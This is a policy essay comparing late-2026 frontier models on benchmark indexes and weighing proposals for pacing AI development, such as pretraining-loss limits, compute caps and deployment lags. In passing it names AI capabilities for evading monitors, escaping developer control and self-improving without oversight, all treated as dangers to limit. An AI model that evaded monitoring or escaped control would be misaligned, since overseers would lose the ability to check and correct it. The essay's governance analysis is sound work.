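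## Who is ahead in late 2026 under each rule?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon at about the same time. Each model has some claim to lead. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra each come first on at least one general index, and neither dominates the other. Whether Neon counts as an advance depends on how narrow the categories of work are.

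### The scores

Most of the independent scores come from two launch reports by Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Fable 5.2's ECI comes from the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026). A third general index, GDPx, comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), it has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most and left out others, such as real estate.

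| Measure | Tester and date | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *General indexes* | | | | |
| ECI | Epoch AI, 11 Nov | 174 | 1st or 2nd | |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis, Nov | 65 | 62 | 61 |
| GDPx | Kan and colleagues, 26 Nov | 16.4% | 19.3% | 10.1% |
| *Single categories* | | | | |
| Coding agents (Coding Agent Index) | Artificial Analysis, 18 Nov | 58 | | 59 |
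| Office work with visual files (MKA) | Artificial Analysis, 18 Nov | 57% | | 56% |
| Physics reasoning (CritPt v2) | Artificial Analysis, 17 Nov | 1st | 2nd | |
| Hard expert questions (HLE-Diamond) | Artificial Analysis, 17 Nov | 1st | 2nd | |
| Scientific research tasks (Terminal-Bench-Science) | Artificial Analysis, 17 Nov | behind | 1st | |
| 3D scenes (AA-3D, Elo) | Artificial Analysis, 17 Nov | 1271 | 1318 | |
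| Robotics (AA-Robotics) | Artificial Analysis, 17 Nov | 75 | 79 | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 62 is an inference. It scored 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, to which Artificial Analysis (2026) had given 57 in October.

On the Intelligence Index, each model ran at its highest effort setting. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task and took 44 minutes, while Neon cost $6.44 and took about 21 minutes. With a limit of $10 per task, Fable's score of 65 wouldn't count, and a score from a cheaper run would have to replace it. In the coding agent comparison, Fable ran one effort setting below its maximum. Each model also worked inside its own developer's coding software, so Neon's one-point lead could come from the software.

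More effort doesn't always improve a model's score. On GDP.pdf, one of the nine benchmarks in the Intelligence Index, Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at the highest setting. GDP.pdf has a weight of 5%, so the better result would have added only about 0.3 points to Neon's index score.

Refusals complicate the scores further. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both have safety classifiers, filters that block requests that seem dangerous. When the earlier Claude Fable 5 had a question blocked, the question went to Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis counted the substitute's answers, so its score blended the two models. The testing company Vals AI published one score that included the substitute's answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. The choice matters a lot on tests such as Agents' Last Exam, where Fable 5 refused about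 35% of the long tasks.

Artificial Analysis labels its Fable 5.2 result "Default Fallback", so the score of 65 probably includes some answers from a weaker model. If so, it measures the system customers use, and the model alone might score higher or lower.

### Applying the rules

Fable 5.2 passes the any-dimension rule because it comes first in physics reasoning and on hard expert questions. GPT-6.2 Astra passes because it comes first in scientific research tasks, 3D scenes and robotics. Artificial Analysis made these rankings before it published Neon's results, but Neon probably would not change them, because its small gains over Gemini 4 Carbon were in office work, visual reasoning and coding.

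The research-task result also helps resolve a conflict between Anthropic's and OpenAI's tables, which implied different rankings on Terminal-Bench-Science. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in an independent test.

Neon's only possible lead among the seven categories is on coding agents, where the table has no score for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra did no better there than GPT-6 Astra, but that doesn't tell us whether it scored above or below Neon's 59. So we don't know whether Neon is ahead under the any-dimension rule.

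No model passes the dominance rule. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra each trail the other in at least one area. Neon trails Fable by one point in office work with visual files, which is thin evidence, but it also has a lower Intelligence Index than both rivals. The index uses the same positive benchmark weights for every model, so Neon must trail each rival on at least one of the nine benchmarks and can't dominate either of them on that set.

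Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are both non-dominated, because each leads in a category. Neon beats Fable on coding agents, so Fable doesn't dominate it, but GPT-6.2 Astra might. If Neon's coding score were two points lower, Fable would dominate it, as it does Carbon. Fable beats Carbon on all four measures where both have published scores: 65 to 60 on the Intelligence Index, 16.4% to 10.9% on GDPx, 58 to 55 on coding agents and 57% to about 54% in office work with visual files.

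Google has no clear best Gemini model. Neon is a point ahead of Carbon on the Intelligence Index but 0.8 points behind on GDPx, and both gaps are small enough to be noise.

Under the index rule, the leader depends on which index is used. Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index by 3 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx by 2.9. The GDPx lead is weak evidence. If each of the 206 tasks were scored pass or fail, the standard error of the gap would be about 3.8 points, or somewhat less because both models did the same tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of 9.2 points over Neon is much harder to attribute to chance.

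Refusals don't seem to explain why the two indexes disagree. Kan and colleagues made a second leaderboard that drops cybersecurity, biology and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), where the filters sometimes intervene, and gives partial credit in law and finance. OpenAI still comes first. The choice of tasks is a more likely reason. The Intelligence Index gives a quarter of its weight to a group of general knowledge and reasoning tests, while GDPx tests professional fields.

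Counting wins doesn't show a clear leader either. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 in three of the five single categories where both have results. Fable 5.2 leads on factual accuracy in AA-Omniscience, with GPT-6.2 Astra second, so adding that benchmark would tie them at three wins each.

### How solid are the category leads?

GPT-6.2 Astra's lead in 3D scenes is probably real. The interval EconoTimes gives for Fable 5.2 implies a standard error of about 13 points. If GPT-6.2 Astra's is similar, the gap between them has a standard error of about 18 points. By the earlier formula, a lead picked from seven categories needs to be about 45 points, and this one is 47.

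The rankings in physics and scientific research are less secure because Artificial Analysis uses only 40 physics questions and 70 research tasks. For two independent scores near 50%, the standard error of the gap would be about 11 points in physics and 8 in research, so a first place in either may mean little unless the lead is large. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, so a lead of 5 or 6 points there would be convincing.

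The robotics test is a research preview of basic tasks, and the best models can already do most of them. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, scores 78, one point below GPT-6.2 Astra. A four-point lead over Fable 5.2 on such an easy test is weak evidence of which model would do better on a hard robotics problem.

The seven categories don't include maths, where models of the previous generation differed. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee reported a record maths ECI of 170 for it. Its software ECI was 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. This fits the finding in Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) that most generations of Claude models do better at software and worse at maths than their general ECI predicts. The maths gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had maths ECIs within a point of their general ECIs.

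The new OpenAI model may have the same strengths and weaknesses as its predecessor. Kan and colleagues call GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering, even though it tops their index. If Fable 5.2 is still behind in maths, then with maths and software added as categories, each company would lead in one more category and the verdicts on dominance would not change.

### A tie on the ECI?

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report an ECI of 174 for Fable 5.2, 5 points above the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Hong says that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the index, which is consistent with a tie at about 174 or a narrow lead for either model.

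Models with the same published value are not necessarily equally likely to be ahead. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were tied for first, according to Mantell and Stewart. In November, Epoch AI's new Bayesian method gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

We can use the second figure to estimate how much a small gap means. Fable 5.1 had an ECI of 166 in October, about 3 points below GPT-6 Astra's November value. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 99% chance that Astra is ahead implies a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference. This estimate is rough because the two values come from different versions of the index. Two models that both round to 174 differ by at most a point, so the chance that a given one is ahead would be between 22% and 78%.

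If an advance requires a 90% chance of being ahead, Fable 5.2 advanced the frontier on 9 November, because its 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is almost four standard errors. Eight days later, GPT-6.2 Astra would not have advanced the frontier if it was tied with Fable 5.2.

Individual models' error bands are wider than this suggests, partly because they include uncertainty shared by the leading models. For a value of 174, a 90% interval as wide as those in Epoch AI's September data would run from roughly 171 to 177.

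The bands also don't cover choices in the method. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the values depend on how Epoch AI treats perfect scores. Epoch AI caps scores at 99.9%, which gives a perfect score log-odds of 6.9, while a cap of 99% would give 4.6. The strongest models get the most near-perfect scores, so the choice of cap is most likely to matter at the top of the index.

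Google's best ECI is harder to determine. Mantell and Stewart put Gemini 4 Argon's ECI at 166 in October, but Argon is older than both Carbon and Neon.

### Coarser and finer categories

The coarsest possible list has one category, so all four rules pick the model that scores highest on the chosen index. With the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 dominates both rivals, and GPT-6.2 Astra is no longer non-dominated. With GDPx, Astra dominates both rivals, including Fable 5.2.

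A milder merger doesn't change how Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra compare. Suppose we combine physics with hard expert questions, and 3D scenes with robotics. Fable 5.2 leads on both parts of the first pair and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on both parts of the second, so each leads one merged category however we weight the parts.

Neon does better under a rule that counts narrower categories. AA-Briefcase, the set of business projects in the Intelligence Index, has a separate rating for presentation quality. Artificial Analysis gives Neon the highest rating, 1,771, ahead of the previous leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 1,726. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had already been tested on AA-Briefcase, so neither can have scored above 1,726. Neon also ranks first in biology, one of the 11 fields in GDPx.

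Kan and colleagues think Neon probably leads in biology because the OpenAI and Anthropic models refuse more of the tasks. If so, Neon is still more useful to a customer who wants a biology task done, but its lead isn't evidence that it has more knowledge of biology. Refusals don't explain the presentation lead.

This table shows the verdicts with one category, with the original seven, and with presentation quality and biology added.

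| Rule | One category (Intelligence Index) | Seven categories | Nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-dimension | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra; Neon unclear | All three |
| Dominance | Fable 5.2 | None | None |
| Non-dominance | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra; Neon unclear | All three |
| Index | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2 on the Intelligence Index, GPT-6.2 Astra on GDPx | Same |

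The index result stays the same in the last column because both indexes keep their published weights. Neon passes two rules in that column despite ranking third on the Intelligence Index and sixth on GDPx. That is generous, since Kan and colleagues consider Neon decisively behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in nearly every field they tested, although some users had declared it the best in the world.

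### A twenty-point gap on a launch page

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5.2 reports a much larger gap on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored about 21%.

The gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra is much smaller on general indexes, at 8 points on the Intelligence Index and 5 on the ECI. If Artificial Analysis added the Remote Labor Index to the Intelligence Index with 10% of the weight and shrank the other weights in proportion, Fable 5.2's lead would grow from 8 points to about 9. Someone hiring an AI agent for freelance work might reasonably care more about the 20-point gap on the Remote Labor Index itself.

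Anthropic published its table eight days before OpenAI released its latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the table includes the older GPT-6 Astra instead. If the test conditions were fair, the two models' scores are enough to support the claim that Fable 5.2 did about twice as well as GPT-6 Astra. The claim that Fable 5.2 leads the category covers every model in the reference set, so one missing model with a higher score would make it false.

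It would be unsafe to fill the gap by guessing that GPT-6.2 Astra is only a little better than its predecessor. It gained 5 points on the Intelligence Index and nothing on the Coding Agent Index, so its gain in one area doesn't predict its gain in another. Anthropic's step from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 also shows that a single release can bring a very large gain on the Remote Labor Index.

Something similar happened with 3D scenes. On 10 November, Fable 5.2 led that leaderboard by 67 points, and EconoTimes reported it as the top model. A week later, GPT-6.2 Astra was 47 points ahead of Fable 5.2, whose score hadn't changed. The EconoTimes report was still right about the models it had covered.

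## Which rule suits which reason for holding back?

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI development would mean or how to do it. This is partly because people want to slow AI down for different reasons, and a rule that suits one reason can be useless for another. For example, a week at the top of a 3D leaderboard wouldn't matter to someone who fears cyberattacks, but it might matter to someone who fears a race between AI companies, because even a brief lead can provoke rivals.

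### Fear of one dangerous capability

If the reason for holding back is fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks, the rule must count a model's skill at attacking computers separately, whatever its maths score. A general index is unsuitable because it can miss a jump in a dangerous skill, as it did with GPT-6 Astra's exploit writing.

The any-dimension rule comes closer when applied only to the dangerous category, but it still compares the model with its rivals. Suppose a government decides that models become dangerous once they can write working attacks for 30% of recent software flaws. A model that raises the record from 1% to 2% counts as an advance under the any-dimension rule, although it is harmless by the government's standard. If one model has already reached 39%, a second model with 38% sets no record, although it is well over the danger line. An absolute threshold, a fixed level of capability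 that triggers a duty whatever rival models can do, classifies both models correctly. It is also easier to check, because testers need access to only one model.

The hardest objection to an absolute threshold is that the harm a model adds depends on what is already available. If criminals can already buy an equally good model elsewhere, holding back a second one may protect nobody and only lose its developer business. This is partly right, but a second model can still add to the danger if it is cheaper, has weaker safeguards, or comes with downloadable weights that nobody can recall. And if each developer could justify a release by pointing to another developer's model, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them. A sensible approach is to use the absolute threshold to decide which safeguards a model needs, and comparisons only to estimate how much harm its release would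 add.

Someone also has to decide where to set the line, and Anthropic found its own fixed capability levels harder to apply than it expected. Noise in the test scores is the easier part of that problem, because the duty can start at a score below the danger line. Suppose the danger line is a long-run solve rate of 30% on a test of 200 flaws. The score of a model at that line has a standard error of about 3 points, so if the duty starts at 25%, the model will score too low to trigger it only about 6% of the time. Some models below the danger line will also trigger the duty.

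### Fear of a race

A company speeds up when its managers believe that a rival is pulling ahead, whether or not careful testing would confirm it. For anyone worried about racing, the right rule is therefore whichever one rivals use to judge who is ahead. A lead in coding may be enough to alarm rivals who compete for programmers' business, but first place on a general index matters more if their investors follow that index. When Anthropic advertised Claude 3 as "leading the frontier of general intelligence", the claim could have provoked competitors even if GPT-4 Turbo was the better model.

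Unreleased models count here only if rivals know about them, and lately they do. In December 2026 Anthropic published data on three internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Criminals can't use that model, but every competitor now knows roughly how far Anthropic has got. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that publishing his company's figures also gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this drawback.

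A rule about perceived leads is flawed because a developer can obey it by keeping its best model in-house and saying nothing. Secrecy is an unreliable way to calm rivals, though, since they may assume the worst about what they can't see, and companies hire one another's staff. An outside auditor could help by confirming that no company is more than an agreed number of months ahead, without publishing any scores. Still, a rule against provoking rivals can only cover what companies announce and sell, so other rules have to cover what they build.

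There is also little evidence that one company's lead causes a race. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that a leading company speeds up the others, but neither has a way to separate that effect from ordinary commercial rivalry, which would push companies to improve their models anyway.

### Fear of AI speeding up AI research

AI systems already do some of the work of building their successors. If better models speed up that work, and faster work produces better models, progress could become too fast for people to supervise. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and Kaplan writes that companies must not allow it "without human oversight".

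Research combines several skills, such as programming, running experiments and judging which ideas are worth trying, so an index weighted towards those skills suits this fear better than a single category does. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) take this approach for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They chose tests for their relevance to AI research and built a capability index, the MCI, alongside METR's time horizons. They found that the time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

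A plain weighted average still lets strengths offset weaknesses. Suppose a model's research output depends on the product of its programming skill and its judgement. A model with 90% in programming and 30% in judgement gets 0.27, while a model with 60% in both gets 0.36, though both average 60%. Tests that require a whole piece of research, from idea to result, avoid this problem because a good score requires the skills to work together.

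Rank matters less here than in a race, because a model can speed up its developer's research even if a rival has a stronger one. The relevant measure is the capability level the company has reached in-house, or how fast it is improving. Anthropic has checked its rate of improvement by fitting a straight line to its frontier models' scores on its internal capability index. The line rises about 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the line, and Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months ahead of the trend.

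Companies could measure the acceleration of AI research directly instead of inferring it from test scores. Anthropic has proposed publishing how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These measures are closer to what people fear. But they show a speed-up only once the new model is at work, whereas a company can run an index of research ability before it uses the model in its own research.

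Outsiders also depend on the company for direct evidence. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions removed information that could accelerate other developers. So concern about racing, one reason for holding back, limited what the public could learn about risk, which is another.

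Even when the evidence is available, the cause of a speed-up can be unclear. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing forum thread, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's best ECI started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with research, but nobody had explained OpenAI's that way, because agents weren't good enough at the time. Perhaps Anthropic scaled up the same kind of training a year later. If so, a jump above the trend line is a reason to investigate a company, but not proof that its models are improving themselves.

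### What the laws compare

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Like the British government's wording, this definition leaves open how to treat models with different strengths. If a model has to match the best score in every category, neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra qualifies, because each trails the other in at least one category. If matching the best score in one category is enough, a small model that excels at one thing might qualify.

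The Act mostly avoids this by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Any two models can be ranked by operations, and a developer can estimate the number before training starts, so nobody has to run a benchmark or find out what competitors have. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it considers benchmark results among other things, so borderline cases can still involve comparing capabilities.

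The presumption also keeps the standard fixed, because the amount of computation used to train a model never changes. Under the definition alone, a model could lose its high-impact status because rivals had improved, even if its own abilities had not changed.

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, defines a frontier model only as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines by absolute harm, roughly an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. It covers such harm from help with weapons of mass destruction, from cyberattacks, and from models that escape their developers' control. California's reason for holding companies back is therefore dangerous capabilities, but it uses training computation to decide which models count as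 frontier models.

That works only as long as dangerous models need a lot of computation. In December 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many far fewer. 机器之心 reports that he included models that had advanced the frontier. A model can therefore be among the best in the world without meeting California's definition of a frontier model. Some of these models might still cross California's threshold once later fine-tuning is counted, and the EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it probably covers more of them.

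Early in 2025, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were relying on the assumption that more pre-training makes models more capable. He thought pre-training might be reaching a limit, with companies turning to methods that let a model reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI's pre-training has since improved a great deal, so the limit wasn't permanent. But his conclusion about the laws still holds, partly because developers have learned to get more capability out of each operation, a reason he didn't stress.

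### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 would measure the result of pre-training instead of the computation used. He argues that techniques for making models good at particular tasks mostly draw on an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a huge amount of data. If he is right, a measure of compression tracks the ability behind all the categories. His claim describes a version of Epoch AI's "deep" world.

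The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, testers show the model a text it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

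$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t.$$

If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%, the terms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss is their average, 0.80. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is $e^L$, here about 2.2. A model choosing among about 2.2 equally likely tokens at each step would have the same loss.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which. At that loss, a model gives the correct next token an average probability of about 50% (geometric mean), up from 37% for GPT-3.5.

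The loss is falling quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, which cover 13 models tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 takes five months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one.

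The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks part of the curve is steep because OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then solved the problem in 2026 and got two years of delayed gains at once. If so, the curve may flatten. The test text is also small, by OpenAI's account, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. These doubts matter more for forecasts than for a limit, since a model with a loss of 0.69 is equally good at prediction however its developer achieved that loss.

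Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until people are better able to understand and monitor AI. Developers would agree in advance on a concrete milestone for this, such as a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. These limits are absolute thresholds, so a company can tell whether it must stop without knowing whether it is ahead.

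### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out later training, mainly reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. The table shows his comparison of OpenAI's models on loss and on Anthropic's internal index, which is related to the ECI. The figures come from *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary by the Japanese news site oaoage.

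| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points below o3. If companies had agreed on a loss limit of 0.88, GPT-4.5 would have crossed it, while the more capable o3 would have been allowed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost identical losses, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

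Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz argues that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, came from the later stages of training, since the loss hardly differed between the two models. Someone using loss alone would have concluded that the frontier had not advanced, even though GPT-5 scored 25 ECI points higher than GPT-4.

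The two measures also diverged in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its earlier trend but the ECI and METR's own index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss scores a model on one token at a time, whereas on most benchmarks a model can write pages of reasoning before it answers. If the hypothesis is right, loss and the indexes measure different quantities, so a limit on one can't replace a limit on the other.

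Pachocki had already listed progress outside pre-training as a weakness of his measure, which is presumably why he also asked for "other measurements". Kaplan's numbers show how large that weakness is.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can shift its loss by changing the training recipe or the format of the test. His third is that if companies can't cross a line in pre-training, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, and he thinks models built that way could be more dangerous.

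Kaplan would rather track several things together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and other companies and to keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers. Kaplan's measures fit the reasons for holding back fairly well, because evading monitoring is itself a dangerous capability and the last item measures what people fear about automated research, but none of them concerns racing. He grants that the evidence so far is preliminary and circumstantial.

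### Gaming the number

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates the gaming problem with a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite, and the model would comply with any limit on how low the loss may go.

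An auditor would notice that at once. A subtler trick would be to have the model always assign a tenth of its probability to a meaningless token that never occurs. Every real token would then get 90% of its usual probability, which would raise the loss by $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105. That is more than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, yet the model's ranking of the real tokens wouldn't change. Auditors who knew about the trick could easily correct for it. Larsen and colleagues worry more about honest changes of method, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, where it may be unclear whether anyone is gaming the measure.

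They also raise a problem that better auditing wouldn't solve. While a limit is in force, companies can keep discovering more efficient training methods without using them. If the limit is lifted or a company breaks it, those discoveries could quickly bring capabilities back close to the old trend. Someone could also steal the discoveries. And they find it plausible that today's pre-trained models are already good enough to be post-trained into a superhuman AI researcher, which would make the limit irrelevant to the research fear.

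They still favour the proposal, though less than some alternatives. They argue that stored-up discoveries make a delay harmful on balance only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that the limit might be lifted only gradually, or never. They would prefer the proposal with a second limit, on research into pre-training methods, and an independent enforcement body, which Pachocki's post doesn't name.

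### Comparing companies

A common limit on loss per token also requires that the measure be comparable across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, argues that it isn't, because Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token is lower and its models look closer to any fixed limit.

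Suppose two models predict a 4,000-character passage equally well, each with negative log probabilities that add up to 900. If one model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72. On OpenAI's scale, that gap is as large as the one between GPT-4 and the models of late 2026, but it reflects no difference in ability. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead gives 0.225 for both models.

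People at OpenAI answered that they weren't making a specific proposal yet and that the adjustment isn't hard. The arithmetic supports the second point. Davidmanheim's complaint is partly that it's inconsiderate for a company that wants a common rule to leave competitors to explain why the first version is unfair to them.

The choice of test text is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI uses its own code, which rivals can't see, and each company would do well on text resembling its training data. For now, the companies' figures measure only how fast each one is improving. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset. It would have to stay secret, because a model that had trained on the test text would get a misleadingly low loss. Unlike with most benchmarks, though, developers would have no reason to make their models look better than they are, since a lower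 loss would bring a model closer to the limit.

### Limits that need no capability score

Some proposals avoid measuring capability, so nobody has to decide which model is best. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an auditor verify it, and cap the share that goes to capabilities research. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and uses more of its machines to serve customers and do safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI research takes off by itself. Somebody would still have to decide which research counts as capabilities research, and a company could label its projects to stay under the cap.

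This kind of cap leaves spare capacity that a company could switch back to capabilities research later. It also gives little protection against a single dangerous skill, because a company could use its whole allowance to improve that skill. It suits worries about runaway research much better than worries about cyberattacks.

Another idea is to restrict which models a company may use for its own AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes a freeze from a lag. A freeze bans using any model above a chosen capability level, so it is an absolute threshold. A six-month lag would allow only models that are at least six months old or no more capable than those the company had trained six months ago.

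Of the two versions of the lag, only the one based on age works without a rule for comparing models. Suppose a company trains a new model that is cheaper to run, slightly better than its old one at coding and slightly worse at maths. The age-based version bans the new model because it is too recent. The other version bans it if "no more capable" means no better in any category, but may allow it if the phrase means no higher on an index. The authors think lags and freezes are about as good as compute caps or slightly worse, and that combining the two approaches would be best if politics allowed it.

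### Is crossing one limit enough?

Pachocki wants limits on several measurements and Kaplan wants to track several, so an agreement would have to specify what happens when a model crosses only some of the limits. Suppose the limits had been a loss of 0.88 and a score of 145 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 crosses only the loss limit, and o3 crosses only the index limit. The agreement would stop both models if crossing one limit were enough, and neither if a model had to cross every limit.

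These are the any-dimension and dominance rules with fixed levels in place of rivals' scores, and they have similar weaknesses. If crossing one limit is enough, each extra limit adds another chance that a noisy or badly chosen test will stop a model. If all the limits must be crossed, a developer can go as far as it likes on the other measurements by staying short of the limit on one. For example, if the agreement required crossing both limits, a company could use reinforcement learning to build a model far beyond o3 without triggering it, as long as the model's loss stayed above 0.88.

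Suppose three measurements are meant to detect the same danger. Each has a 5% chance of flagging a safe model and a 20% chance of missing a dangerous one, and their errors are independent.

| Crossings needed to stop a model | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 14% | 0.8% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 10% |
| All three | 0.01% | 49% |

Requiring all three crossings misses almost half the dangerous models. Someone who thinks a missed model would be catastrophic should accept the 14% false alarm rate, particularly if an alarm leads to more testing before a halt. In practice the errors would overlap, because a developer that trains for one test often does better on similar ones, so the error rates in the three rows would be closer together.

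The calculation doesn't apply when the limits cover different dangers. A model that is excellent at evading its monitors is a problem even if it is average at everything else, so crossing one limit should be enough. But people use both loss and a general index as signs of overall capability, so it makes sense to weigh them together before deciding that a model has gone too far. A reasonable agreement would therefore have one limit for each danger, any of which could stop a model. It could combine several measurements to decide whether a model has crossed a particular limit.

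Existing laws contain both kinds of rule. In the EU, a model comes under the extra duties if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. California applies its strictest duties only to developers that have both trained a model above the computation threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with little revenue could therefore train the most capable model in the world and face only the lighter duties.

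An agreement of the kind Pachocki wants would also need a rule for resuming development. Each of his limits comes with a milestone that would allow developers to go past it. If a model has crossed two limits, better monitoring might justify lifting the one on evading monitors but not the one on automated research. The safer rule is to require the milestone for every limit the model has crossed, so someone has to write a separate milestone for each danger before any company reaches it.
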